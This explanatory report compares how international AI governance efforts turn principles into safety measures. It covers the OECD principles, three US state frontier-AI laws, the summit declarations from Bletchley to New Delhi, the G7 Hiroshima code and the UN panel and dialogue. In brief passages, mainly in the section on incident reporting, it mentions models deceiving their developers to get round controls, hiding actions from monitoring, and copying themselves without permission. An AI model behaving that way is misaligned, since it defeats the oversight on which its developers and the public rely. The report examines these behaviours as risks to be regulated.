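# Why international talks on AI governance agree on principles but not on safety measures

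## How a principle differs from a safety measure

Since 2019, governments and international organisations have issued many declarations on how people should build and use artificial intelligence, most of which endorse the same few principles. A principle is a general aim, such as transparency, accountability or human oversight, that states endorse without settling who must do what by when. A safety measure is a specific act that lowers a risk or reveals one, such as testing a model before release or telling a regulator about an accident within a set number of days.

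Governments have agreed on very few safety measures that are binding or that an outsider could check. Tony Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, finds that the existing frameworks are too narrow, leave out too many countries, cannot be enforced, or have more than one of these faults. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, expects that putting the UN's principles into practice will be harder than designing them. People disagree about whether this means the talks have stalled. Negotiators often agree on aims before duties, so the same declarations can look like an early step in a slow process or a substitute for that process.

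### Where the common principles come from

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI on 22 May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which takes in fairness and privacy
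- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability.

Human oversight comes under the human rights heading, as one of the safeguards that developers and users should put in place.

A month later, at their summit in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. This broadened support for the principles considerably, because the G20 includes China, India, Russia and Brazil, none of which belongs to the OECD. UNESCO's member states followed in November 2021 with a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is much longer but also lists transparency, accountability and human oversight. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time but had already endorsed the other two texts. By the end of 2021, nearly every government in the world had endorsed some version of the same principles.

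The OECD revised its Recommendation in May 2024, mainly to address generative AI. Its transparency principle applies to "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. They should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" that helps people understand what AI systems can and cannot do, tells them when they are dealing with one, and enables anyone harmed by an output to challenge it. They should explain in plain terms the data and reasoning behind an output only "where feasible and useful". Under the accountability principle, AI actors should be "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and manage risk systematically at each phase of the system's life.

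Suppose a company has trained a powerful model and wants to follow both principles. The Recommendation does not specify whether the company should publish its safety tests or give them to a regulator, whether it should report a dangerous malfunction within a day or in a line of next year's annual report, or whether it must let an outsider inspect its work. Another company could make the opposite choice on every point and have an equally good claim to be transparent and accountable. Some of this looseness is deliberate, since the OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field. The only firm deadline in the operative text requires an OECD committee to report on the Recommendation within five years of its revision.

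### How much the agreement on principles is worth

Companies, universities, professional bodies and charities had been publishing lists of AI principles for several years before the OECD did. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether the lists agreed. The published version, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, describes their method as a scoping review, a way of mapping a scattered literature. They left out academic papers and laws. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), a document qualified if it came from an institution, referred to AI in its title or description, expressed a moral preference for some course of action, and was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The researchers found 84 documents, coded them by hand and grouped the codes under eleven principles.

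Five of the eleven principles appeared in more than half of the 84 documents: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them.

Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principles differed on what each principle means, why it matters, whom and what it applies to, and how to carry it out. Many documents called for more disclosure, for example, but they differed on whether to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limits, investments in AI or its possible impact. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility. Different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or "industry", and they differed on whether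 an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is.

A document counted towards the total for transparency if it used any of several related words, such as "explainability" or "disclosure", so a high total is evidence of little more than a common vocabulary. Issuers in the United States and Britain produced over a third of the sample. It includes no Chinese issuer, and the language rule would have excluded a text in Chinese, so the G20's endorsement in Osaka is better evidence that China accepts these words. Other reviews, with different samples and methods, have identified different core principles. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* compares several of these reviews and finds that only justice and fairness appear in every list.

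Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that even real convergence would not settle much. The argument starts from medicine, whose ethical principles closely resemble the ones that AI bodies have adopted, and where they have influenced practice. Mittelstadt attributes this to four supports that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient first. AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
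- Doctors inherit a long professional history, with settled ideas of good and bad conduct.
- Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing boards.
- Legal and professional bodies can hold doctors to account.

Mittelstadt also makes an argument that does not depend on the comparison with medicine. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" have several conflicting meanings, and people can hold any of them in good faith. Two parties may therefore sign the same sentence and discover their disagreement only when somebody tries to apply it. Mittelstadt concludes that wide agreement on a principle does not justify any particular requirement derived from it, and that each step from the general to the specific needs its own justification.

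This last point matters more for international talks than Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine. That comparison concerns a trade and the people who practise it, whereas governments routinely turn aims into duties through legislation. But a government that endorsed accountability in Osaka did not commit itself to annual audits of its AI companies, and it can oppose them without contradicting itself. Mittelstadt still finds the high-level consensus encouraging, and would count the approach a success if it led to strong regulation with clear duties to the people whom AI systems affect. Medicine got some of its firmest rules late and after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the US research law of 1974 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study.

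### The six blanks

To turn a principle into a safety measure, somebody has to fill six blanks:

1. Who must act?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must they do?
4. By when?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows a breach?

A promise is an operational commitment, whether or not it is legally binding, if it specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do and by when, and who checks compliance. If any of these is missing, outsiders will have trouble telling whether anyone has broken the promise, which leaves little basis for a penalty. The OECD's transparency principle states in broad terms who must act and what they must do, but it does not specify a trigger, a deadline, a checker or a penalty.

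### Legal force and precision are separate scales

The difference between a principle and a safety measure is separate from the difference between soft and hard law, though people often call principles "soft" and measures "hard". Hard law creates a legal duty under a treaty or national law, while soft law carries political weight but no legal duty. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for a Council of Europe committee, classes the many published AI guidelines as soft law. The OECD distinguishes its Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that does not abstain, from its Recommendations, including the one on AI, which are political commitments that governments should do their best to fulfil.

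Whether a text is binding does not determine how exact it is. A treaty can bind its parties to duties so general that almost any conduct would satisfy them, as much of the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI does. The OECD's Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits is voluntary, yet it sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods for the loans that governments use to help their exporters. Some company pledges on AI are similarly specific, and the EU's AI Act is both binding and detailed.

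A single law can be more precise in some parts than in others. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, obliges the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a developer would treat a model as capable of causing a catastrophe. The developer writes most of the content and chooses the thresholds, but the duty is fully binding, and the state can fine a developer that does not comply with its published framework.

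### From "transparency" to a duty to report incidents

Three American states have turned principles into specific legal duties for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. California did so with SB 53, and New York with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 in the form set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, into law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The table shows how California and New York turned transparency into a duty to report incidents, and how Illinois turned accountability into a yearly audit.

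| Blank | California SB 53: incident reports | New York RAISE Act: incident reports | Illinois SB 315: audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What triggers the duty? | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that one has occurred, or having grounds for a reasonable belief that it has | Qualifying as a large developer |
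| What must they do? | Report the incident to the state | Report the incident to the state | Hire an independent auditor |
| By when? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after qualifying if that is later |
| Who checks? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The auditor, whose redacted report goes to the state |
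| What follows a breach? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from loss of control over a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws set at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event of certain kinds. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and so materially raises catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is harmed, but theft of a model's weights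 that injures no one does not.

*Example: one incident, two deadlines*

On the morning of 1 March 2027, a developer's engineers find strong signs that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring during ordinary use and that the danger is serious, though nobody faces an immediate threat. Under the RAISE Act, the company must report by the morning of 4 March, because the engineers already have facts that support a reasonable belief. Under SB 53, it has 15 days, until 16 March, if what the engineers found on 1 March counts as "discovering" the incident. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a company still investigating might argue that the 15 days had not begun.

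In both states every frontier developer has to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. A small company with a very large model therefore faces no fine under these provisions if it ignores its duty to report. New York's final text also sets lower fines than the earlier bill, which had maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary.

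Incident reporting is only one interpretation of transparency, and not an obvious one. The OECD's transparency principle does not mention incidents. It mainly covers what users and affected people can learn, whereas incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act go to a government office and are exempt from public-records law. The public gets an annual summary without names, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Both laws also include a requirement much closer to the OECD's wording. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

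### From "accountability" to a yearly audit

The Illinois legislature set detailed rules for audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and may see any material the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

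The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework, follows it, publishes the reports that the law requires and has working internal controls. As in California, the developer sets the thresholds in its framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass even if its model is unsafe.

Illinois, California and New York share a commitment to accountability, but only Illinois requires an audit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), identifies this as the most significant difference between the three laws. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 describes a yearly third-party audit, to start in 2030 so that the young AI auditing industry had time to grow. The law as passed only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors were involved. The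 Illinois bill met little resistance, passing the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### Where two governments could part ways

These three legislatures belong to one country and were regulating many of the same companies, and the later drafters borrowed heavily from the earlier texts. That is probably why the definitions match so closely. The legislatures still differed on the deadline, the trigger for reporting, the checking body, the need for an audit, and how to update the rules. New York lets its regulator write new rules, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Two national governments, with less in common, would have more room to disagree.

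A safety measure has to specify who must act. A revenue threshold of $500 million suits a country whose leading developers are big private firms, but it fits less well where a state laboratory or a new company might build the most capable model. The New York and Illinois laws place duties on a "person", defined as an individual, a company or some other non-governmental body, which appears to exclude government laboratories. Two states that suspected each other's military programmes could hardly leave that gap in an agreement.

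What should trigger a report is equally undecided. One government might want to hear about near misses and stolen weights, and another only about deaths. A threshold of 10^26 operations covers models trained with enormous computing power but misses a dangerous model trained with less. Deadlines look easiest to negotiate, since governments could compromise anywhere between 72 hours and 15 days, but a short deadline means reporting on suspicion, while a long one allows time to confirm the facts.

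Countries would find it harder to agree on how to check compliance. In all three states the company reports to domestic authorities, and even the Illinois auditor is a firm that the developer picks and pays. A foreign government would have to trust those authorities or ask for its own access to some of the country's most closely guarded commercial and military secrets. Penalties would also have to work differently. An attorney general can take a company to court and recover a fine, but no official has that power over countries. A government that finds another in breach of an AI agreement would have to rely on whatever remedy the two had written into the agreement, or apply pressure of its own.

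## What AI summits and the G7 have agreed

Outside the United Nations, governments have discussed the safety of frontier AI mainly at a series of summits that Britain began in November 2023 and at the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies whose meetings the EU also attends. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes the summits as gatherings of governments, industry and civil society to establish norms for AI. Neither the summits nor the G7 can make law, and governments choose whether to endorse the closing texts.

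| Summit | Main text | Endorsers | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
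| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and kept it largely to frontier AI. Every country there signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories were worried about deliberate misuse and about losing control of models that do not do what their makers intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

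The declaration is much vaguer about duties. It says developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluation and other appropriate measures. This loosely fills two of the six blanks, who must act and what they must do, but the text has no trigger, deadline, checking body or penalty. The governments agreed to study the risks together, to develop policies that could differ from country to country, and to meet again in 2024.

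Bletchley also had two results that were more specific. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, and leading AI companies supported a role for governments in testing models before and after release. The summit commissioned a review of the evidence on AI risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the review, which became the International AI Safety Report.

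South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the short Seoul Declaration. An attached statement of intent led to a network of national AI safety institutes. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Ministers from a larger group of countries then signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which came closer to a safety measure than any other declaration in the series.

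The ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped somebody make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They committed to identifying thresholds at which such risks would become severe unless reduced, and to developing proposals for discussion before the next summit, in France.

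Ministers at the Seoul summit set a date only for proposing thresholds, which would have defined when a duty applies. They had not agreed what anyone would have to do once a model crossed a threshold. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

### Paris

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it jointly with India. The closing statement has six priorities. The first is wider access to AI to reduce digital divides, and others include innovation, the future of work and environmental sustainability. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority, alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". In a short passage, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments that came out of them.

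The Paris statement contains no thresholds, does not mention the proposals that ministers promised in Seoul, and fills none of the six blanks on safety.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement, for different reasons. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A more specific statement might have won over Britain while making American support even less likely.

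### Who endorsed the New Delhi Declaration

The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit came out late on Saturday 21 February, rather than on Friday as most people had expected, according to Fortune (2026). Press reports from before its adoption conflict with later ones on how many countries endorsed it and whether the United States was among them.

The fullest official copy of the list of endorsers attached to the declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects. The list includes the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

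Most of the conflicting numbers come from different stages of a growing list:

- At the close of the summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported.
- Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. This explains the "89 countries and the EU" in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), which leaves out the UN agency.
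- Colombia's endorsement brought the number of countries to 90. An earlier official copy, on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026), has 89 endorsers in all and lacks Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

The headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) does not match the count at any of these stages, and the article itself gives 88. It also reports that about 118 countries took part, so more than two dozen seem to have attended without endorsing the declaration.

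### From catastrophic harm to access

The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, which India called "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Only the passage on security and trust touches on safety. In it, the endorsers noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

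The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". It also omits "transparency", "accountability" and "human oversight", the principles that governments had been endorsing since 2019. Because it leaves these principles out, it is a poor example of governments agreeing on principles but failing to turn them into measures.

The declaration also requires very little of its endorsers. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In six places the endorsers "take note" of something, such as a charter on access to AI or a playbook for training workers. Diplomats use that phrase to acknowledge a document without approving it. None of the six items is a safety measure. These light requirements help to explain how the United States could endorse the declaration at a summit where its delegation rejected global governance of AI.

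New members account for only part of the change since Bletchley. In 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Twenty-seven months later, 26 of them (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention harm.

The promises that hosts sought from companies changed too. In Seoul, companies undertook to set out how they would manage severe risks. In New Delhi, they made separate voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and settings. These commitments have little to do with the dangers that the Bletchley signatories described, though they are useful, and poor performance in a widely spoken language can be a safety problem.

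The new subject suited many of the countries that joined later, since most have no frontier developers and want affordable access to the technology. Some hoped that the New Delhi summit would help middle powers to shape AI and stop its benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. Fortune judged the week to have been "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, sees a wider pattern of governments being drawn more to investment than to comprehensive policy, and notes that many governments that might have copied the EU's rules have turned elsewhere.

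### What happens between summits

The summit series has no charter and no permanent staff. Each host chooses the title, sets the agenda and leads work on the closing text, so a government that cares about a subject has to persuade each new host to take it up again. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper for officials from member states, shows that a revised draft of the New Delhi text was already circulating on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final version.

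In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo for the Oxford Martin School, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) count the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi as progress, along with the announcement of hosts through 2028. But they argue that the series still depends on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limits its long-term effect on policy.

At Seoul, ministers promised to propose thresholds in time for a meeting that a different government would run, and no standing body was responsible for collecting the proposals or asking why they were missing. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, had its own chair and a secretariat in the British government. It continued to appear after the summits had turned to other subjects, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. This suggests that work with permanent staff is more likely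 to continue when the host changes, but it does not prove that a secretariat would have saved the Seoul proposals, because writing a report is easier than agreeing on a threshold.

Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks of participation, so that the large public event does not displace sustained work on governing frontier AI. They also want a more durable secretariat, hosts that coordinate on the agenda, and technical meetings to complement the summits.

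This would probably improve follow-up, since somebody would keep a record of what governments had promised and when it was due. However, if a separate frontier track admitted only the countries that build or test frontier models, it would exclude most of the governments that joined in Paris and New Delhi, and Oweke already criticises existing frameworks for excluding too many countries. Better organisation would also do little about governments that do not want to be bound. China declined to sign in Seoul and the United States in Paris, and reminders from a secretariat might not have changed either decision.

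### The Hiroshima code and what companies report

The G7 also changes its host every year, but it handed the follow-up to its AI code to the OECD, which has permanent staff. Japan, which held the presidency in 2023, began the Hiroshima AI Process that May. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. It contains eleven actions, many of them much closer to safety measures than anything in the summit declarations. Developers should, for example:

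- test systems for risks throughout development, including before release, with a mix of internal and independent external testing
- watch for misuse and incidents after release
- publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do
- share information about incidents with other companies, governments and researchers
- disclose their policies for managing risk
- protect model weights against theft
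- use watermarks or similar methods, where technically feasible, so that people can identify AI-generated content.

The code also lists dangers that developers should look for, including help with making weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves.

The code describes in some detail what developers must do, and it roughly ties some of the testing to a system's release. It is less clear about who must act, because it sets no threshold for which systems count as the most advanced. It also sets no deadlines for reporting incidents and no penalties. The G7 left each jurisdiction free to implement the code in its own way.

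In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework, a long questionnaire based on the code, to fill part of the remaining gap. Companies explain how they identify and classify risks, whether they use outside testers, how they secure their models, how they handle incidents and how they label AI-generated content. They also describe their safety research and their work on social problems. The OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

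The framework makes companies easier to compare because they all answer the same questions in public. But the answers mostly concern procedures. A developer can fully describe how it handles incidents without disclosing any, whereas California's SB 53 requires a report on each critical incident. Developers can also decline to take part without penalty. The OECD does not audit the answers, so outsiders need other evidence that companies do what they claim.

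The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, alongside a meeting of its digital ministers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from the Brookings Institution, describes an update that includes more sources of data. It came with efforts to get more organisations to use the OECD's existing system for classifying incidents. A shared classification would help governments compare incident reports, which they cannot do if they count different events.

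### Évian

A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. They adopted nine declarations, and the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The French government had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce, who joined the leaders at a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The leaders also discussed securing supply chains and sharing information about incidents.

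Their clearest commitments on AI concerned children. As Tanner and colleagues summarise them, the leaders called for:

- products with safety built in from the design stage
- AI systems suited to the user's age, such as chatbots that adapt their language when they talk to a child
- coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse
- a shared framework among advanced economies in place of separate national rules.

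These commitments are more specific than the New Delhi text because they identify a group to protect and some of the actions required. Tanner and colleagues report no deadline for them and no body to check compliance. Agreement was probably easier here than on frontier models because all the G7 countries already outlaw the sexual abuse of children and have police forces that cooperate against it. Making a chatbot speak differently to a ten-year-old also doesn't require a country to reveal anything about its military or its most advanced research. Agreement on child safety is therefore weak evidence that the same governments could agree to inspect one another's frontier developers.

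The G7's priorities had already begun to resemble those of the summits. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity that focused on helping governments and small businesses adopt the technology. Ministers, officials and the OECD continued work on the Hiroshima process, but without much public support from the leaders.

### The AI100 verdict

The best-known recent judgement on this record comes from AI100, a Stanford University project that asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026, from a panel of 12 chaired by Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The eleventh of its 12 main conclusions is that AI governance is fragmented, that governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security, and that they agree on little about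 where it should go (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that draws on an article in Japan's *Yomiuri*, gives a harsher version of the panel's findings, in which international talks on AI safety brought no progress. In this account, summits, treaties and declarations appear piecemeal, and the declarations have no legal force and do not shape what others regard as required. The panel also criticises the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and observes that discussion has moved from safety to economic benefit. The Russian headline refers to a five-year cycle of talks, but five years is the interval between AI100 reports, and the summits had been running for three.

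Much of this fits the record. Neither the four summit declarations nor the Hiroshima code creates a legal duty, and the wording of the declarations shows the change of subject. The talks have also fragmented. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, as Tanner and colleagues recount, the G7 met in Évian, the UN opened its own dialogue in Geneva, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed. In Washington, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

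The talks have arguably made some progress. The Hiroshima code was a list of intentions in 2023, and by 2025 companies were answering public questions about it. The Seoul summit produced written commitments from 16 companies, though people may disagree about how well the companies kept them. In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, Hodes describes the summits as maturing but warns that rivalry between the United States and China could break up the structure before it is firmly established. Hodes founded AI Safety Connect, which works on this kind of diplomacy, and so has some stake in its success.

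The claim that the talks have had no normative effect also looks too strong. Participants at the July 2026 forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that Chinese AI law includes risk categories from the international safety reports. According to the same summary, California's SB 53 draws partly on the International AI Safety Report. The forum's rules kept speakers anonymous, and lawmakers in either place might have chosen similar categories anyway. The declaration signed at Bletchley was not binding, but if these accounts are right, the review that began there has influenced binding rules in both China and the United States.

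## What the United Nations has agreed

The United Nations gives every country a seat in talks on AI, unlike the summits or the G7. Since 2024, its members have agreed mainly on how to hold those talks. They have set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a yearly meeting to discuss it, but neither can make rules for countries or companies. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member, but it made none at its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI in September 2026.

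### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

In 2023 an advisory body set up by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to govern AI together. Guterres dates the present process from that call, according to a UN record of a speech in July 2026. The General Assembly gave the process its mandate on 22 September 2024, when it adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact covers digital technology in general, from internet access to data, and one of its five objectives concerns AI. Member states committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on how to govern it, but left the details to later negotiations.

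Those negotiations took 11 months. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The General Assembly cannot normally impose duties on member states, but it can create bodies inside the UN and assign them work. Resolution 79/325 therefore fills several of the six blanks for the UN itself. The Panel must report every year and present its findings at each Dialogue. The resolution fills none of the blanks for a company that trains a frontier model, or for the government of the country where that company is based.

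### What the Panel may study

The Panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts rather than as government delegates. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific review commissioned at Bletchley, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* reported that observers have compared the Panel with the IPCC, the UN's climate science body.

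Like the IPCC, the Panel reviews existing research instead of running its own experiments, and under the resolution its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. For example, the Panel could report that a certain kind of test catches a certain kind of failure, but could not recommend that governments require the test.

The resolution also limits the Panel to AI outside the military domain. The Panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, which governments discuss separately under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, or models that armed forces build for their own use. The limit probably made consensus easier, since governments guard their military programmes more closely than anything else in AI. The Panel can still assess the best-known frontier models, because they are commercial products. It has already published a brief on AI agents that broke into computer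 networks, a skill with military uses.

The consensus of August 2025 did not last. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

### Why the Dialogue ends in a summary

The Dialogue is open to all member states. Companies, charities, academics and technical bodies can also take part if they register, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains. Each Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who are ambassadors to the UN. Governments do not negotiate or sign the summary.

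This has advantages. Ministers can speak frankly without worrying that a sentence in the closing text will later count as a promise by their government. Nobody can weaken the text by threatening to withhold a signature, and the co-chairs can record a disagreement instead of hiding it in vague wording. The resolution also fixes the Dialogue's list of subjects, which includes the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, whereas the agenda of each summit is set by its host.

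The summary of a Dialogue cannot commit any government, because no government signs it. Even if every delegation supported reporting AI incidents within 72 hours, the summary could only record that support. Governments would have to negotiate separately to turn it into a commitment.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that the Dialogue's universal membership makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder, because all countries must find a way past the lowest common denominator.

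### The first Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. Delegations came from 163 countries. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, along with more than 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Some accounts give higher numbers, such as EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, which reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

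IISD, a Canadian research institute, reported that Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. According to Tanner and colleagues, he also renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons and proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and a 2030 deadline for running all AI data centres on renewable energy.

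Civil society groups wanted the co-chairs to write specific prohibitions into their summary. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists mass surveillance using biometric data, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

Delegates discussed four clusters of subjects from the resolution, each in its own session. The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI ran for almost three hours, according to the recording that accompanies the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*.

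### The four areas of convergence

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- **The promise of AI.** AI could do much for development and people's lives, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
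- **Divides in capacity.** Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- **Human rights and children.** Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children from AI-related harms, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- **The need for cooperation.** No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

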